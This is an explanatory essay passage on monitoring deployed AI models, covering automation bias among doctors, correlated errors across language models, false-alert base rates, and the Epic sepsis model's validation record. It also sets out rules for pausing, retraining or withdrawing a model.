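Training in the use of AI is also only a partial defence. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors chose the correct diagnosis 76% of the time,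 compared with 91% for the others. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, accuracy in those cases fell by about 29 percentage points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the doctors consulted the recommendations, so the effect on those who read them was probably larger.

An AI system can improve people's average performance even if they rarely catch its mistakes. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading X-rays, correct AI feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 points, while incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8 points overall and 9.6 among students. Given the overall figures, the feedback would help on average even if it were right in only about a quarter of cases.

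Missed mistakes are a serious problem for monitoring, however. Suppose reviewers see the model's answers first and notice only a quarter of the errors. They would then make about 2 corrections in the 20 scanner records instead of 8, and the chance of reaching the three-error alarm would fall from over 99% to 32%. Reviewers of a monitoring sample should therefore record their own answers before seeing the model's. This takes longer, but it is practical because a targeted sample is small.

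### The same error everywhere

Human readers often make different mistakes, so a second reader may catch what the first missed. A second model is a less reliable check. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

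Models from the same company agreed more, but accurate models also tended to share errors even when they came from different companies. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it tended to overestimate the accuracy of weaker models because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

Two models can give the same wrong answer without having the same flaw. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that most models are prone to choosing certain wrong options, so a fair comparison has to account for how likely models are to choose each question's wrong answers. This helps explain why errors are correlated, but it doesn't make a second model a better check, because an error that both models make will pass whatever its cause.

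Adding more models doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because they can make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. If the errors had been independent and each model had been right 80% of the time, the majority would have been right on 99.6%. Weaker models can also pull a vote below the best model's score, but they can't explain a gap as large as the one between 84.3% and 99.6%.

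*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three language models from different companies on 568 forecasting questions. At that correlation, averaging the forecasts of three equally accurate models reduces the variance of their error by only 15%, compared with 67% if their errors were independent. Some correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. But correlations among human forecasters are typically only 0.1 to 0.3, according to the study.

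Shared judgments can also leave a person without alternatives. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job description. With random rankings, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so error doesn't explain the whole difference. But if one employer's model ranks an applicant too low, the next employer's model is likely to do the same.

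### Why most alerts can be wrong

Systems that look for rare events can also produce mostly false alerts, even when they detect most of the events. Suppose a model screens 1,000 cases, of which 10 (1%) are true events. It detects 90% of the events, or 9, and wrongly flags 10% of the other 990 cases, or 99. Only 9 of its 108 alerts, or about 8%, are correct.

Because 92% of the alerts are false, it is tempting to dismiss them without reading them. The share of correct alerts falls as the disease becomes rarer, so a figure from one hospital may not hold at another.

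#### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, an American supplier of hospital software, released a model in 2018 that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

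The model generated alerts in 18% of hospital stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the patients with alerts had sepsis. Doctors had already promptly given many of these patients antibiotics, and the alerts identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 patients with an alert.

Karandeep Singh, the study's senior author, explained the gap between the two AUCs in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, although hospitals bill differently, and had dated its start to when a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, and could use clues from their actions. Wong, Otles and colleagues counted only scores from before the doctors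 intervened.

Kamran and colleagues later found that the model's AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they counted only predictions made before treatment. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across external validations. The problem extends beyond sepsis. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's models generally did worse in outside tests than in the company's own, and varied widely in performance.

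In 2022 Epic released a second version, which each health system can train on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues compared the two versions on about 227,000 hospital visits at four health systems. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version silently on about 198,000 visits at a fifth health system. The table gives results per visit or stay.

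| Test | Version | AUC | Sepsis cases detected | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2018–2019 | 1 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Four health systems | 1 | 0.65–0.84 | 60% | 7–14% |
| Four health systems | 2 | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Fifth health system | 2 | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |

The second version did better than the first at all four sites, which is good evidence of an improvement because both versions scored the same patients. The first row is not directly comparable with the others because it uses a different definition of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues scored the same predictions under three standard definitions and got AUCs of 0.94, 0.89 and 0.85. A hospital that changes its definition can therefore mistake the resulting change in AUC for a fault in the model.

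The higher AUCs also include many easy comparisons. In Dutta and colleagues' study, patients went home from the emergency department after 68% of visits, and very few of these patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the department, the AUC was 0.75 instead of 0.89.

It is unclear how much the second version depends on doctors' actions. Dutta and colleagues report no significant loss of performance before doctors recognised sepsis, but their AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before doctors ordered a lactic acid test, which is often a sign that they suspect sepsis. At the other four health systems, the same restriction lowered the AUC by at most 0.02.

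Better predictions may not improve patients' health. Dutta and colleagues found only one study in which the Epic model appeared to reduce deaths. That study compared patients before and after the alerts began and identified sepsis from billing codes, so better detection of mild cases could explain the apparent reduction.

### Comparing ways to monitor a model

The fastest checks don't need true outcomes. One of these, the input drift test, compares recent inputs with those from training or an earlier period. A common version, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, compares the shares of old and new values that fall below each point and takes the largest gap. With 1,000 records in each set, a gap of about 6 percentage points is significant at the 5% level. Even a complete change in the scanner's images would shift the overall shares by at most 2 points, so detecting it would require about 9,200 records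 in each set. Testing each scanner separately avoids this problem. With a million records in each set, a gap of only 0.2 points is significant, so the developer should also decide how large a gap matters.

Drift tests can flag harmless changes. They also miss changes in how the inputs relate to the outcome if the inputs look the same, as may have happened with Google Flu Trends.

Counting the model's alerts is even simpler. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) studied the first Epic model at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The share of patients with an alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases to 21% three weeks after. Total alerts rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan paused the alerts three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient,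 following complaints from nurses.

In the week that began seven days after the first case, the share of patients with alerts across all 24 hospitals combined was already higher than in any of the previous nine weeks. An automatic check on the combined figures could therefore have given staff a reason to question the alerts before the complaints did. It would not have shown whether the alerts were wrong, because the hospitals had cancelled routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker, which could also have raised the share. The study did not measure the model's accuracy.

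Outcome checks measure accuracy, but only after a delay. Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUC weekly for just under six months and found no drift. They had about 240 sepsis cases a week, enough to measure the overall AUC to within about 0.03. A subgroup with 2% of the cases would have had about five a week, so a weekly check could easily miss a failure there. The stratified review described above can catch some of these failures when experts can judge a record without waiting for the outcome.

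#### Alarms for unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution alarm flags individual inputs that look unlike the training data. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ming, Yin and Li, 2021) found that these alarms do worse when an unfamiliar input contains a spurious cue from the training data. Ming, Yin and Li trained networks to sort waterbirds from landbirds, then tested them on scenes of land or water with no bird and on unrelated pictures such as house numbers. They set the alarm to accept 95% of familiar images and counted how many unfamiliar ones it accepted.

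| Background matched the bird in training | Birdless scenes missed | Unrelated pictures missed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 19% |
| 70% | 74% | 37% |
| 90% | 74% | 51% |

The networks classified 94% of the birdless water scenes as waterbirds. In the cow example, a model with the same fault would label a goat on grass as a cow and raise no alarm. But the spurious correlation explains only part of the result. At 50%, the background carried no information about the bird, and the alarm still missed 60% of the birdless scenes, probably because they resembled the training photographs. The results also varied widely between training runs, so the rise from 60% to 74% is uncertain on its own, although Ming and colleagues saw similar trends on other datasets.

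Alarms based on the network's internal representations did much better on unrelated pictures. In the 70% condition, two such methods missed under 1% of these pictures but still missed 58% and 69% of the birdless scenes. A low error rate on obviously strange inputs is therefore weak evidence that an alarm will catch the dangerous ones, which contain the suspected cue without the core feature. These experiments used small networks and methods from 2021 or earlier. A developer with a newer alarm should test it on inputs of this dangerous kind.

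#### Abstention

A model can also abstain and pass a case to a person when its confidence is low. In the cow example, a model that combines both cues is 99.4% confident when they agree and 68% confident when they conflict. If it answers only when its confidence is above 90%, then on photographs like those it was trained on, it passes 14% to a person and gets 99.4% of the rest right.

In the region where the background is uninformative, the cues conflict in half of the photographs. The model passes those to a person, which prevents many errors, but its accuracy on the rest falls to 90% while its stated confidence is still 99.4%. The rise in abstentions from 14% to 50% is a useful warning that appears before anyone has labelled a photograph. It also sends more than three times as many cases to people, who may not have time for them.

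No single method detects all of these failures, so a reasonable minimum is to track inputs, alerts and abstentions by subgroup every day, review a small stratified sample blind every week, and check true outcomes as they arrive.

### When to pause, retrain or withdraw a model

The rules for pausing a model should be written before launch, because people who depend on a system will find reasons to keep it running. The rules should name the measurements that trigger a pause, the person who can order it and the procedure that replaces the model. Hospitals in Wong, Currey and colleagues' study could not test both versions of the model silently because they depended on the alerts for patient care. An organisation in that position needs a working substitute before it can pause the model.

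Pausing is usually reversible, so it doesn't require proof of a fault. Suitable triggers include four errors in a sample of 20 from one subgroup, an alert rate outside its usual range, and an unannounced change to equipment or record-keeping. The pause can be partial. In the scanner example, the developer could switch the model off for that scanner and keep it running for the other 98% of records. If the substitute is much worse than the model, the developer should require stronger evidence before pausing everything.

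Retraining makes sense once the developer knows the cause and has data from the new conditions. If the scanner's software changed the images, new labelled scans from that scanner may solve the problem. Automatically retraining on whatever the system records is riskier, because those records may contain the effects of the model's own alerts. A retrained model is a new model, so it needs the subgroup and external tests again. The old version can run silently beside it for comparison, as it did at the four health systems.

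A model should be withdrawn if it does no better where it is used than a simple baseline or existing practice, if nobody can find the cause of repeated failures, or if its errors can't be measured. Someone also has to make sure that people stop using old versions. According to Wong, Currey and colleagues, more than 100 organisations were still using the first Epic model in August 2025, nearly three years after the second was released.

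### What fast systems gain

Slowing a system down so that people can check every answer would often defeat its purpose. No hospital has enough staff to reassess every patient every 15 minutes. When the second Epic model correctly predicted sepsis, its alert typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before doctors showed signs of recognising it, depending on the health system. Dutta and colleagues cite research that associates each hour's delay in treatment with a 4% increase in deaths. That association doesn't prove that earlier alerts save lives, but the possible benefit is large enough to justify careful trials.

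Automated checks can run just as fast. At 10,000 records a day, the system receives 20 from the unusual scanner in under two and a half hours. Software could select them for blind review as soon as the manufacturer announces an update. If the manufacturer first installed the update on a tenth of the scanners, reviewers would have 20 records after a day, and the fault would cause about 7 extra errors that day instead of 74.

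Scale can also help detect errors. If 100 hospitals use the same model and each reviews 35 random records, together they have the 3,500 needed to detect the overall rise in errors, which is more than any of them could review alone. They can share error counts without sharing patients' records.

Other models can provide a quick second opinion, though this helps less when the models tend to make the same errors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomized trial in which 72 doctors could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, half of which contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the average judgment of three other models. That group scored 7.6 points higher, although the margin of error runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

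The researchers had inserted those errors themselves, so the other models had no particular tendency to make the same ones. Those models would probably catch fewer of ChatGPT's own mistakes. A check that uses different information, such as a laboratory result or a second sensor, is less likely to repeat the model's error.
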